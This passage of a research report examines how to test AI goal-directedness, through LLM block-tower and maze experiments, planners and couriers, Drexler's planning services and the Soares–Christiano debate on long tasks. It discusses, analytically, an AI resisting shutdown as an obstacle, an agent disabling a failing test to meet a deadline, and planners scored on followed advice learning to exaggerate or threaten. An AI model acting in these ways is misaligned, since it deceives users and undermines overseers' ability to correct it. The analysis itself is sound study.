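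Langosco and colleagues distinguished this from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. The raw success rate can be misleading, because the character may run into the coin on its way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.50%. This small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

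The character's skill at running and jumping doesn't completely settle why it missed the coin. Langosco and colleagues note that a program trained with the coin in only one place might not recognize it elsewhere.

### Willingness and ability in language models

A language model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may be unable to do better, or it may not have made full use of its abilities. Tom Everitt and colleagues designed the experiments in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* to tell these apart. They define the goal-directedness of a system on a task as

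GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance),

where each term is an average over many attempts.

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model isn't told their heights, but it can measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per reading. Averaging repeated readings reduces this error. For an 8-centimeter block, it falls from 0.8 centimeters with one reading to 0.2 with 16.

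With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model could average 17 if it measured as carefully as it can, but its towers average 16. Its GD is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model whose towers also average 16, the most its abilities allow, has a GD of 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model can do by giving it parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to work out the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The other tasks were harder, and each had its own tests.

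| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Measuring a block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers as well | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
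| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, which the model has to correct, and a 20% chance of returning an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 centimeters, which is taller than any block can be. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built a poor pair of towers without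 doing so.

The building results show why success alone is a bad measure of goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on the full plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the full task, but about as many as their results on the separate parts predicted, so they scored close to 1.

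Another test measured persistence more directly. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could then start again or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness tended to rebuild more. The number of readings in the single-block task gave a similar ranking, but it is a less reliable sign of effort because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

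If a model underperforms partly because it lacks willingness, encouragement should help. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in some runs of the information-gathering task, and told it in others that its answer didn't matter. The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

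Some other explanations are less likely, because the models nearly always understood how the parts of a task fit together, and the greater length of the larger tasks didn't account for the drop. But the method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the small tests. A model that underperformed equally on every task would seem to have little ability, so it would get a high score for using its ability fully.

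A low score also doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops after one reading might be pursuing such a goal quite consistently. The results also come from early 2025 models in a world of at most five blocks (apart from the falling tower), so they are weak evidence of how hard current models try.

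### Mirrored grids and useless keys

Arghal and colleagues changed a model's environment and also examined its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model chose a best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes in grids without inner walls, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong.

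They then mirrored the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. So, unlike the CoinRun program, the model wasn't relying on a preference for a particular corner or direction.

In a further test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The experimenters also applied contingency degradation to the key by removing the door but leaving the key, which made fetching it pointless. The model mostly passed, picking up the key in only 17% of runs, but 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often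 than in the same grids without a key (71% against 76%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training texts that keys mean progress in games. Its behavior resembles the habit of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after long training, although the model's habit comes from text. Goal-directed behavior therefore has to ignore irrelevant changes as well as respond to relevant ones. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests for both. A model chooses one of six actions, such as taking option A, deferring the decision or vetoing it. The experimenters decide in advance which action is right in each situation and keep this out of the prompt. They check whether the model's choice changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when they add irrelevant cues. They score only the action, not the model's explanation of it.

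A wrong move in the maze could also come from an error in the model's internal map. Arghal and colleagues investigated this by training *probes*, small programs that try to read what is on each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

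This is plausible, but 58% is weaker evidence than it seems. In open parts of a grid, two of the four moves often lead toward the goal, so even an inaccurate map would make some mistakes look sensible. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the recovered map did, at about 87% against 83%. Allowing for several possible goal positions raised the map's figure, but also made more moves count as right.

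It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced activity at every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text.

### What a failed test can mean

When behavior doesn't change as expected, the system may not be pursuing the outcome. It could also be that the system can't respond, that it hasn't detected the change, or that the change was too weak to matter.

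| Possible reason | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No such goal | A rat keeps pressing out of habit | Confirm that it refuses the food when someone offers it |
| No ability | A language model gets lost in a maze | Test the skills it needs separately |
| No knowledge of the change | The cheese has moved but the mouse hasn't found out | Inform the system, or let it see the results, and test again |
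| Change too weak | A person still likes the devalued snack | Offer the snack and see whether they take it |

These checks depend on one another. A test of ability shows what a system can do only if the system is willing to do it, and a behavioral test of knowledge requires both willingness and ability. Arghal and colleagues ran into this problem when they hid parts of the grid until the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and toward known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but still backtracked for no reason. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because they couldn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

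*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) makes a related distinction between an ability, which is what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition, which is what it does when its abilities are intact. To look for a disposition with a devaluation test, an experimenter could set an AI agent's reward to zero, with or without telling the agent. Not telling the agent would test whether it notices that its actions no longer earn reward, while telling it would test how it responds to that information.

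Machines suit these experiments better than rats do, because experimenters can start every condition with an identical copy of the agent. Suppose an agent has learned to collect tokens for points, and the experimenter makes the tokens worthless but tells only one of two copies. If only the uninformed copy keeps collecting tokens, it probably does so because it doesn't know about the change. If the informed copy keeps collecting too, the experimenter can explicitly ask a third copy to leave the tokens alone. If the third copy does, inability to stop doesn't explain why the informed copy kept collecting. The agent may have a habit of collecting tokens, or it may want them for their own sake. Giving it a different way to get tokens would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that wants tokens should use the new way as well.

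## What each definition says about a system that only writes plans

A rat presses the lever itself, and a language model in a maze moves from square to square by its own choices. A plan generator, or *planner* for short, leaves the acting to others. There is nevertheless a short argument that it has a preference over world states:

1. A planner predicts the outcomes of many possible plans and puts the plan with the best predicted outcome first.
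2. When circumstances change, the order of the plans changes too, so that the plan at the top still leads to the same outcome.
3. A ranking that follows an outcome through changed circumstances is a preference for that outcome.
4. A planner therefore has a preference over world states.

A planner might send a driver over the bridge, by ferry when the bridge is closed, and around the lake when the ferry isn't running either. The three plans share only a destination. The planner changes the route to reach it, unlike a mouse that always turns right wherever the cheese is. Still, every step of the argument that this makes the planner goal-directed is open to question.

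### Ranking outcomes in a model

Step 1 isn't true of every planner. One might store a route for every pair of towns, as Block's machine stored conversations. Another might have learned to write plans that resemble the ones in its training texts. Neither would have to rank anything. This doesn't matter under a purely behavioral definition, because a planner that gives a good route in every changed case behaves as if it had compared all the routes.

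If a planner does compare plans, we still need to know what it is comparing. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A *selection* process can construct any of its options, gets direct feedback on how good each one is, and tries as many as it has time for. Only its final output matters. For example, an algorithm might try many settings for a neural network and return the best. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path. Each turn affects which turns are possible later, and by the time the full result is known, it is too late to choose a different path.

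Search and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one real game and can't take back its moves. To choose each move, it searches through many moves that it never plays. Demski thinks the best way we know to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. A system that only writes plans does the search but isn't a controller. A route planner, for example, may compare a thousand routes, but the driver is the one who has to follow a route.

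Demski compares the distinction between search and control to the one between a map and the territory. We judge a search by how good its choice is according to its model, and a controller by what actually happens. Suppose a flood has carried away a bridge and nobody has updated the map. The planner still ranks the route over the bridge first, because it is the best route on the map, and the driver ends up at the river. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a system with a wrong model may search for good plans but optimize nothing in its surroundings. Step 1 therefore shows only that the system ranks *modeled* outcomes.

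That doesn't refute the argument, because people rank modeled outcomes too, like the walker who believed a mistaken neighbor. But the walker could look elsewhere after missing the shop. The planner had finished its work before the driver left, so it made no second attempt from which an observer could learn more about its preference.

Step 2 is on firmer ground. Demski was responding to a paper that counted only systems with an internal search as optimizers, and a researcher who had worked on that paper defended the choice in the comments. Given a very unfamiliar input, a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well by its own standard, whereas a controller may just stop working. The thermostat wired to a cooler is an example. (The researcher had little confidence in this argument, since some controllers may cope with a wide range of inputs without searching.)

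### Asking for something else

The closed bridge and the missing ferry changed the driver's circumstances but not the request. If the request also changes, for example from the harbor to the hospital, the plans no longer lead to one outcome, because the system writes a route to whichever destination the driver asks for.

Paul Christiano has suggested a way to test whether a system that is good at finding the action that would produce the most of some outcome X also wants X. The test is to ask it which action would produce the most of Y. A system that wants X will still pursue X, while one that is only good at predicting the effects of actions will serve Y just as well. Christiano considers this difference crucial to arguments about the dangers of AI, because a user who can change what a system pursues by changing the request controls its goal.

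The most informative requests conflict with the suspected goal. If an observer suspects that a route planner favors a certain shop, they can ask for routes to other places, such as the library. If many of these routes go past the shop even when this adds a few minutes, something besides the request is affecting the planner's choices. One such route is weak evidence, because the shop may be on the way. The observer can also ask for a route that avoids the shop. A chess program that plays to lose on request as skillfully as it otherwise plays to win has no lasting preference for winning.

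One can still defend the argument by attributing a more general preference to the planner, such as that people get to wherever they asked to go. This preference is over world states and fits every request, so no change of request can count against it. MEG has the same limitation. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the request among the target variables, and when it is included, the planner gets the maximum score, as the taxi driver does.

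Alternatively, the planner may prefer only that its answers be correct. The difference matters when people ignore a correct plan or do something else with it.

### Drexler's planning services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even a planner far more capable than any person can work without any preference about whether anyone follows its plans. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task. A service for engineering design, for example, might have one component that turns a client's wishes into specifications and another that proposes designs, simulates them and scores them. Neither component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

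Such a service does resemble the systems that people worry about, since it models the world, makes plans and talks to clients. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that a system that only answers questions could recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler replies that this depends on how developers score the advice. Let *V* be the value of the result if the client follows a plan, and let *f* be the probability that the client follows it. If ignoring the plan has a value of 0, there are two possible scores:

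- *f* × *V*, the result that the advice can be expected to produce
- *V*, the result that it would produce if the client followed it.

Suppose a shop owner asks how to increase profits. The values below are in thousands of dollars.

| Advice | Value if followed (*V*) | Chance that the owner follows it (*f*) | *f* × *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan, described honestly | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Weaker plan that sounds exciting | 7 | 90% | 6.3 |
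| Good plan, with exaggerated promises | 10 | 90% | 9 |

A planner scored by *f* × *V* does best by exaggerating, and if it can't exaggerate, it recommends the weaker plan. A planner scored by *V* recommends the good plan. Exaggerating doesn't change its score, so Drexler claims only that such advice is neutral about manipulation.

For this to work, the developers have to treat following the plan as an intervention. Suppose they instead estimate *V* by averaging the results of past clients who followed each plan. A plan full of accounting jargon might put off everyone except experienced owners, who tend to do well anyway. Its average would be high because of who followed it, and a planner trained on such averages would learn to write jargon. Drexler argues that the value of an outcome given an action doesn't depend on how likely the action is. This holds for the result of making a particular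 client follow the plan, but it can fail for an average over clients who chose to follow it.

A planner scored by *V* still ranks outcomes, so the argument partly applies to Drexler's proposal. The planner has a conditional preference. If the client is going to follow some plan, the planner ranks a large profit above a small one, but it doesn't rank having its plan followed above having it ignored.

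The ranking may also be incomplete. Clients often can't reduce costs, benefits and risks to a single number, so Drexler suggests offering them several options. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and costs $5 in tolls, another takes 30 minutes and is free, and a third takes 35 minutes and costs $2. The planner can drop the 35-minute route because the free one is faster and cheaper. It can then let the driver choose between the other two, without needing a utility function that puts a dollar value on time.

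Showing that a planner's choices are consistent with maximizing a utility function also doesn't help settle whether the planner is goal-directed. Drexler points out that a system can't reveal inconsistent preferences if it acts only once or not at all.

Drexler also expects that making a service more efficient will remove whatever doesn't help with its task. This is less reassuring about persuasion, which helps with the task if developers reward planners for attracting users. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favor appealing advice over good advice, as it already favors attention-grabbing news stories that are often false.

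### A planner and a courier

This section compares the definitions using an example invented for this report. A north road and a south road lead to a town. Each day exactly one of them is open, with equal odds. A planner learns which one is open and names a road. A courier follows the plan with probability *e* and otherwise stays home. The planner always names the open road, so the courier reaches the town with probability *e*.

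If *e* is above 0, the goal of arrival predicts all the planner's choices, so the planner's MEG toward arrival is 0.69, the maximum for two options. If *e* is 0, the plans don't affect whether the courier arrives, so the planner's MEG is 0.

| Chance that the courier follows the plan (*e*) | Chance of arrival if the planner names the open road | Chance of arrival if it picks a road at random | MEG toward arrival |
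|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A planner whose courier follows one plan in a thousand gets the same MEG score as a planner whose courier follows them all, because MEG does not depend on the scale of the utilities. Naming the open road has an expected utility of *e* and naming the closed one has an expected utility of 0, so changing *e* only rescales the expected utilities. Finding out how much influence the plans have requires measuring *e* separately.

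The score does reflect influence if the planner can choose how much influence it has. Suppose the planner can word the plan plainly or add a false threat of dismissal, and the courier follows the plain version 50% of the time and the threatening version 90% of the time. With two roads and two wordings, the planner has four options. The table compares three planners that always name the open road.

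| Wording | MEG toward arrival |
|---|---|
| Always adds the threat | 1.39 |
| Adds it half the time | 0.43 |
| Never adds it | 0.08 |

The planner that never threatens the courier scores close to 0 even though all its plans are correct, because a planner trying to get the courier to the town would usually add the threat. In Drexler's terms, a planner scored by *f* × *V* would learn to add it. A planner scored by *V* would be indifferent between adding the threat and leaving it out, so it might choose the wording at random and score 0.43.

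### Three changes

When only one wording is available, a planner that only reports which road is open behaves exactly like one that aims to get the courier to arrive. An experimenter can try to tell them apart by making three changes, one at a time, and telling the planner about each.

| Change | Planner that only answers the question | Planner that steers toward arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The other road opens | Names the newly open road | Names the newly open road |
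| The courier starts doing the opposite of each plan | Names the open road, so the courier takes the closed one | Names the closed road, so the courier takes the open one |
| Nobody reads the plans | Names the open road | Has no reason to prefer either road |

Step 2 of the argument relies on changes like opening the other road, but such changes don't distinguish the two planners. Success after such a change supports a preference for correct answers as much as a preference for arrival.

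The contrary courier does distinguish them, as did the phone user who always turned the opposite way. Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which a person may override a program's decisions before they take effect. The program's best policy generally depends on how the person overrides it, so their graph has an arrow from the rule for overriding to the program's policy. The graph for the planner that only answers the question has no such arrow, because that planner writes the same plans whatever the courier will do with them.

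The standard form of MEG does not capture this difference. It gives both planners a score of 0.69 for arrival, even when the courier does the opposite of every plan. The version that allows negative scores gives −0.69 to the planner that only answers the question.

A planner might also keep naming the open road because it can't predict where the courier will go. The experimenter can check this by asking it where the courier will go after each possible plan. If it answers correctly and still names the open road, this explanation is wrong.

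Naming the closed road isn't conclusive either. It is a false answer to "Which road is open?" but a correct one if the request was "What should I tell the courier so that they get there?" To apply Christiano's test, the experimenter can ask what to tell the contrary courier so that they *don't* get there. A planner that takes its goal from the request will name the open road. If the planner names the closed road again, which sends the courier to the town, it may have a preference for arrival that doesn't come from the request.

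### When nobody reads the plans

The second condition on terminal edges is that a system stops responding to a change when its choices have no effect. For a system that only writes plans, we can test this by having nobody read them.

Suppose the experimenter treats the rule that determines which road leads to the town as a mechanism. While the courier reads the plans, both planners respond when the other road opens. When nobody reads them, the planner that only answers the question still names whichever road is open, just as the wooden door warps in damp weather whether or not anyone needs to open it. Its response therefore isn't a terminal edge, and the procedure doesn't label its plan a decision about arrival. For the planner that steers toward arrival, the choice of road no longer affects whether the courier arrives. If it breaks ties consistently, as the theorem assumes, it names the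 same road every day, regardless of which is open. Because its response disappears, the procedure labels its plan a decision and arrival its utility.

In practice, a planner that steers toward arrival might keep naming the open road out of habit, like the person who presses a disconnected button at a crossing. Careful plans that nobody reads are therefore weak evidence that a planner isn't aiming at results. It is stronger evidence that a planner was aiming at results if it stops checking which road is open once it knows that nobody will read its plans, since it probably checked before because of the effects its plans would have.

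### Is the road report an input or a mechanism?

This analysis treats the open road as part of a mechanism, and the morning's news as how the planner learns that the mechanism has changed. One could instead treat the news as an input, an object-level variable that the planner observes before it writes each plan. The planner's policy is then to name whichever road the news says is open, and this policy stays the same when the other road opens and the plan changes.

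The choice affects the result. Suppose the experimenter can change only which road is open and whether anyone reads the plans:

| | Report as a mechanism | Report as an input |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the other road opens | The policy changes | The policy stays the same |
| Planner that steers toward arrival | Agent | No agent found |
| Planner that only answers the question | Not an agent | Not an agent |

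If the report is an input, the policy of the planner that steers toward arrival still depends on whether anyone reads the plans. This dependence isn't a terminal edge, because the courier's reading matters only as a means of arrival, just as the ice mattered to the mouse only as a means. To find the agent, the experimenter has to change what the reports mean, for instance by having the road office announce the closed road instead of the open one from now on. The planner would then name the road that isn't in the report, but it would stop adjusting to such changes if nobody read the plans.

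Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to make clear which variables are mechanisms. They mention an earlier analysis that caused confusion by drawing a policy as an object-level variable. If mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next, a report that changes every morning is an input, and a landslide that closes a road for a year is a mechanism. But a planner may handle both the same way, by reading a notice and naming the other road. It would be odd to count the planner as an agent just because the notice described a longer closure.

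### The planner, the courier and the training process

As with the phone and the walker, the verdict also depends on what we count as part of the system. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Software allows even more choices. An observer could treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers as part of the surroundings. This choice can even change which policy is best.

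The table shows four boundaries for the planner that only answers the question. The courier follows every plan, except in the last column.

| What the system includes | A road closes during the trip and the other opens | The courier does the opposite of each plan |
|---|---|---|
| The planner alone | The plan stays the same | It still names the open road |
| The planner and the courier | The courier gets stuck | The courier never arrives |
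| The same pair, with a new plan at every obstacle | The courier turns back and takes the other road | The courier keeps taking the closed road |
| The planner and a training process that rewards arrivals | The plan stays the same until someone asks again | Retraining produces a planner that names the closed road |

By the standards of Rosenblueth and colleagues, a single plan is like the snake's strike, because the planner receives a signal from the road before it writes the plan and none afterward. The planner and courier together are plastic, because the courier arrives whichever road is open in the morning, but they aren't persistent. If the courier calls the planner again at every obstacle, the pair becomes persistent too, although neither of them has changed. People often use planners this way because nobody can plan for every obstacle in advance. Calling the planner repeatedly also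 makes the intentional stance more useful, because "they are trying to get to the town" now predicts what the pair will do at the next barrier. Applied to the planner alone, that description predicts nothing beyond what "it names the open road" already does.

In this loop, the goal comes from the request that the courier repeats. If the courier asks for the harbor halfway through the trip, the pair goes to the harbor, because a planner with no memory of earlier calls can't keep planning for the old destination. A short program could do the courier's job by storing the request, calling the planner every minute and sending the answers to a delivery robot. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into complete agents like this, and he considers the possibility that agents might emerge from them unintentionally a real concern.

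Calling the planner repeatedly does not help with the contrary courier. Each time, the planner names the open road, and the courier takes the closed one, turns back and asks again. The planner and courier can correct errors only while their corrections have the usual effect, as with the thermostat wired to a cooler. A planner that detected the pattern and started naming the closed road would meet the causal definition more easily than one that only produced plans more often.

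Including the training process can distinguish otherwise identical planners. Suppose developers reward one planner when couriers arrive and train another by comparing its answers with the road office's records. If all the couriers in training follow their plans, both planners learn to name the open road, and no experiment on the finished planners can tell them apart. If the developers repeat the training with contrary couriers, the planner rewarded for arrivals learns to name the closed road, while the one graded against the records still learns to name the open road. By the causal definition, the first planner and its training process together form an agent that pursues arrival, while the second planner and its training process form one that pursues correct answers.

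But grading a planner on accuracy doesn't always make it indifferent to what happens. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' two-part system is graded only on how well it predicts the reward, yet it and the actor together seek reward. A planner graded on its forecasts of how its own plans will turn out could also affect the world by recommending plans with easily forecast results, such as having the courier stay home every day. Grading its answers against road records avoids this problem, because the planner can't change which road is open.

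Miehling and colleagues describe an agentic system as people, AI agents and their surroundings interacting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* likewise considers how each component works by itself and with the others. This approach lets us say that the loop pursues arrival but the planner alone doesn't, without deciding which is the real system.

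Another of Drexler's reasons not to treat a group of services as a single agent is that a client can communicate with each one separately. Before the courier leaves, someone can ask a rival planner which road is open, or ask it to look for mistakes in the plan. Modeling the planner and the courier as one agent leaves out this opportunity. A second opinion would catch a planner that names the wrong road, but it wouldn't stop a courier from doing the opposite of what the plan says.

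## Whether success at long tasks requires wanting an outcome

A courier who asks for a new route at every roadblock will reach more towns than one who follows the first route to the end. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that long tasks in general favor systems that keep returning to a target in this way. The argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks in a large and complicated world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
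2. A system can overcome such obstacles reliably only if it returns to the same target after each one.
3. To return to one target despite obstacles is to want an outcome, in the behaviorist sense.
4. A system that succeeds reliably at long tasks therefore wants some outcome.

Step 3 is just Soares's definition, so the argument depends mostly on step 2. A system that switched to a new goal at each obstacle would seldom reach its original one. Soares considers the connection almost tautological, and thinks an AI that succeeded at long tasks without coming to want more would be "a contradiction", or at least extremely surprising.

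Soares was answering people who thought language models had refuted the old expectation that advanced AI would pursue goals. The models of 2023 did seem to want very little, but they were also bad at long projects such as large feats of engineering, and Soares took these to be the same fact. A later review of the essay illustrates this with two imaginary speakers. One is glad that language models don't work hard toward distant goals, because this makes them less dangerous, while the other is sorry that nobody can yet use them to found and run a company. Both are describing the same trait, which developers are trying to change.

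Soares then claims, admittedly with even less argument, that the outcome the system wants need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Aliens who watched early humans might have concluded that humans were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that humans had wanted other things, such as good meals and friends who admired them, which used to lead to descendants. An AI could likewise pursue something that merely correlated with success in training. If it was also very good at getting past obstacles, people who tried to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to get past.

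One can accept the first claim without the second. The review also points out that a system can want several things at once. It might want to finish a long task and to act honestly and helpfully, and honesty and helpfulness might take priority whenever they conflict with finishing the task.

### Planning for every obstacle in advance

A plan generator might avoid step 2 if its plans already contained a response to every obstacle, but Soares had argued earlier that the world, and even chess, is too complicated for such plans. If a player's opponent always has 30 legal moves, a plan with one reply to each needs 30 replies for the first turn, 27,000 for the third and about 590 trillion for the tenth. Chess programs avoid this by working out a reply only to the position that arises.

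Planning research fully in advance takes a lot of time as well as memory. A biologist who planned a series of experiments this way would have to work out what every possible result would mean, including the many that never occur, and interpreting some of them would require new concepts. A plan to do each experiment and then think about the result is much shorter, but whoever follows it must be able to do that thinking.

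Soares concludes that a system asked for a complete plan to do something hard can respond in only four ways. The first two are to report that it found no plan and to run out of time or memory, and either makes it useless. The third is to propose a plan that involves running another reasoning system, whose goals then matter. The fourth is to give one action at a time and ask for results as they come in, in which case its own goals matter.

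It is less clear how many tasks are like this. Suppose a player has a fixed list of 40 moves. If the opponent makes the expected reply 98% of the time, the list will work in 45% of games. At 90%, it will work in only about 1.5%. Engineers often make outcomes more predictable by allowing for surprises in the design, such as by building a bridge to carry several times the expected load. Soares also grants that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

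In the discussion below the essay, one commenter suggested that an AI that only answers questions could design a fusion power plant, and explain how to manage the project, without wanting anything. Another replied that such an AI would have to foresee obstacles at least as well as an agent does, because it couldn't wait to see which ones came up. That may be true, but having to think more about the plant doesn't show that the system has a preference about whether anyone builds it.

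### Asking for one step at a time

The obvious response to the chess example is to ask for the next move after each reply. A commenter proposed doing the same for long tasks in general, asking the system at each point which action would now be best. Soares had already listed this as one of the four possible responses, and thought calling such a system an "oracle" would only give people false comfort.

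Whether Soares is right depends on what carries over from one question to the next. A system with a lasting preference could pursue it through hundreds of small answers. If nothing carries over except the request, the goal comes from the request, as it did when the courier called the planner again at every obstacle.

The same commenter described a way of training that might make lasting preferences less likely. An agent works toward an objective six months away. A person rates how much each hour of its work seems to help, and training rewards those ratings instead of the final result. For example, a programming agent could meet a deadline by switching off a test that keeps failing. Training on results would reward this if the product shipped on time, but a reviewer who noticed it would give it a low rating. The agent might learn to want good ratings, but it could get those within the hour.

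The reviewer may, however, miss the disabled test or give a low rating to a good idea they don't understand. The commenter accepted that judging steps might produce a less capable agent, but doubted the loss had to be large, and noted that training mainly on distant results is very expensive. The argument was also based on the language-model agents of 2023, whose persistence came largely from instructions and programs that people had written and could read. The commenter conceded that the argument would be weaker for agents that got most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

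A company can spend ten years building a railway even though many of its employees only want to satisfy their bosses this month. Another commenter objected that such a company still contains plenty of wanting, since the bosses want to satisfy their own bosses. The reply was that none of these wants has to extend as far into the future as the project does, and that how far ahead a system's wants extend greatly affects how dangerous it is.

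### Finding ways to get something without wanting it

Christiano, who proposed the test of changing the request, thinks more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things, but he also thinks Soares overstates the connection with long tasks. A language model asked how to achieve X will already suggest ways around obstacles. Connecting it to tools might make it want X by Soares's definition, but the user could still change the request, and arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't control or test for.

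Christiano therefore objected that the argument shifts between two senses of "want". In the first, any system that completes a long task wanted the result by definition. In the second, a system that wants something will get around tests and safety measures to obtain it. A system can want something in the first sense without wanting anything in the second.

A defender answered that controllable wants are still wants. Soares's title refers to wanting in general, not only to hidden or uncontrollable wanting, so one can ask whether long tasks require wants before asking whether people will be able to see and direct them. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, but the danger then needs a separate argument, because the four steps don't imply that a system will resist a person who changes its target.

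Chess programs cause a similar difficulty, because they have no response to an opponent who tips over the table. One commenter argued that if such a program still wants to win, then knowing what a system wants does little to help us predict what it will do outside its task, and if the program doesn't want to win, then a system can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything. Soares can reply that the program's wants cover only legal moves. The question is then whether longer tasks lead to wants that cover more kinds of obstacle, including ones the user would prefer the system to leave alone.

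People also pursue many goals and then drop them without a struggle. A commenter compared some human goals to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to preserve the goal of making pies. Another replied that the owner's desire for money does persist. Both descriptions could fit an AI agent, which might pursue a target through every obstacle in a task and drop it when the task ends or the user cancels it. Step 2 requires only that the target last as long as the task.

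Christiano suggests that lasting wants might arise in a different way. A system that gets high reward in many different situations may come to want reward itself, or something that has always gone along with reward. This tendency should grow as systems become more competent, whether their tasks are long or short. Christiano would therefore expect an agent that has learned from millions of ten-minute tasks to want reward or something close to it, while Soares's argument gives no particular reason to expect strong wants until the agent can handle long tasks.

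Critics also asked for predictions. One was 70% confident that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore and, if so, 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that the disagreement was about what "tool-like" meant, which nobody had said how to measure.

### What an agent has to know

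Another commenter appealed to the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often summarize as "anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system." According to *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the theorem shows only that there is a best controller that always responds to the same state with the same action. A controller that took the same action in every state would meet that condition.

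Richens and Everitt prove something closer to the usual summary. They consider an agent that learns how someone has changed its environment, for instance by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it, and then makes one decision. If the agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, an observer can work out the causal structure behind its utility from its decisions alone. (There are exceptions, but only for environments with very finely balanced probabilities.)

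A simple case shows how. An agent bets on whether a road will flood, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that the road floods 30% of the time, so the agent bets that it will stay dry. The experimenter now tells the agent that, with probability *r*, someone will flood the road on purpose. The chance of a flood becomes *r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), which passes one half when *r* is about 0.286. An observer who sees the agent change its bet at this point can calculate the original chance of a flood:

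(0.5 − *r*) / (1 − *r*) = 0.3.

The experimenter then repeats the test after making it rain. If the agent changes its bet when *r* is about 0.167, it puts the chance of a flood after rain at 40%. If rain tended to coincide with floods but didn't cause them, making it rain wouldn't change the bets.

Bellot and colleagues' medical AI example seems to conflict with Richens and Everitt's result because the two assume different evidence. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer sees how the agent acts after each of a very large set of changes to its environment, and that the agent knows about each change. In the medical example, the observer has unlimited records of the AI's choices, but only from a single environment, and can't tell which causal model the AI relied on.

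If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may leave out weak causal links. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, although Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

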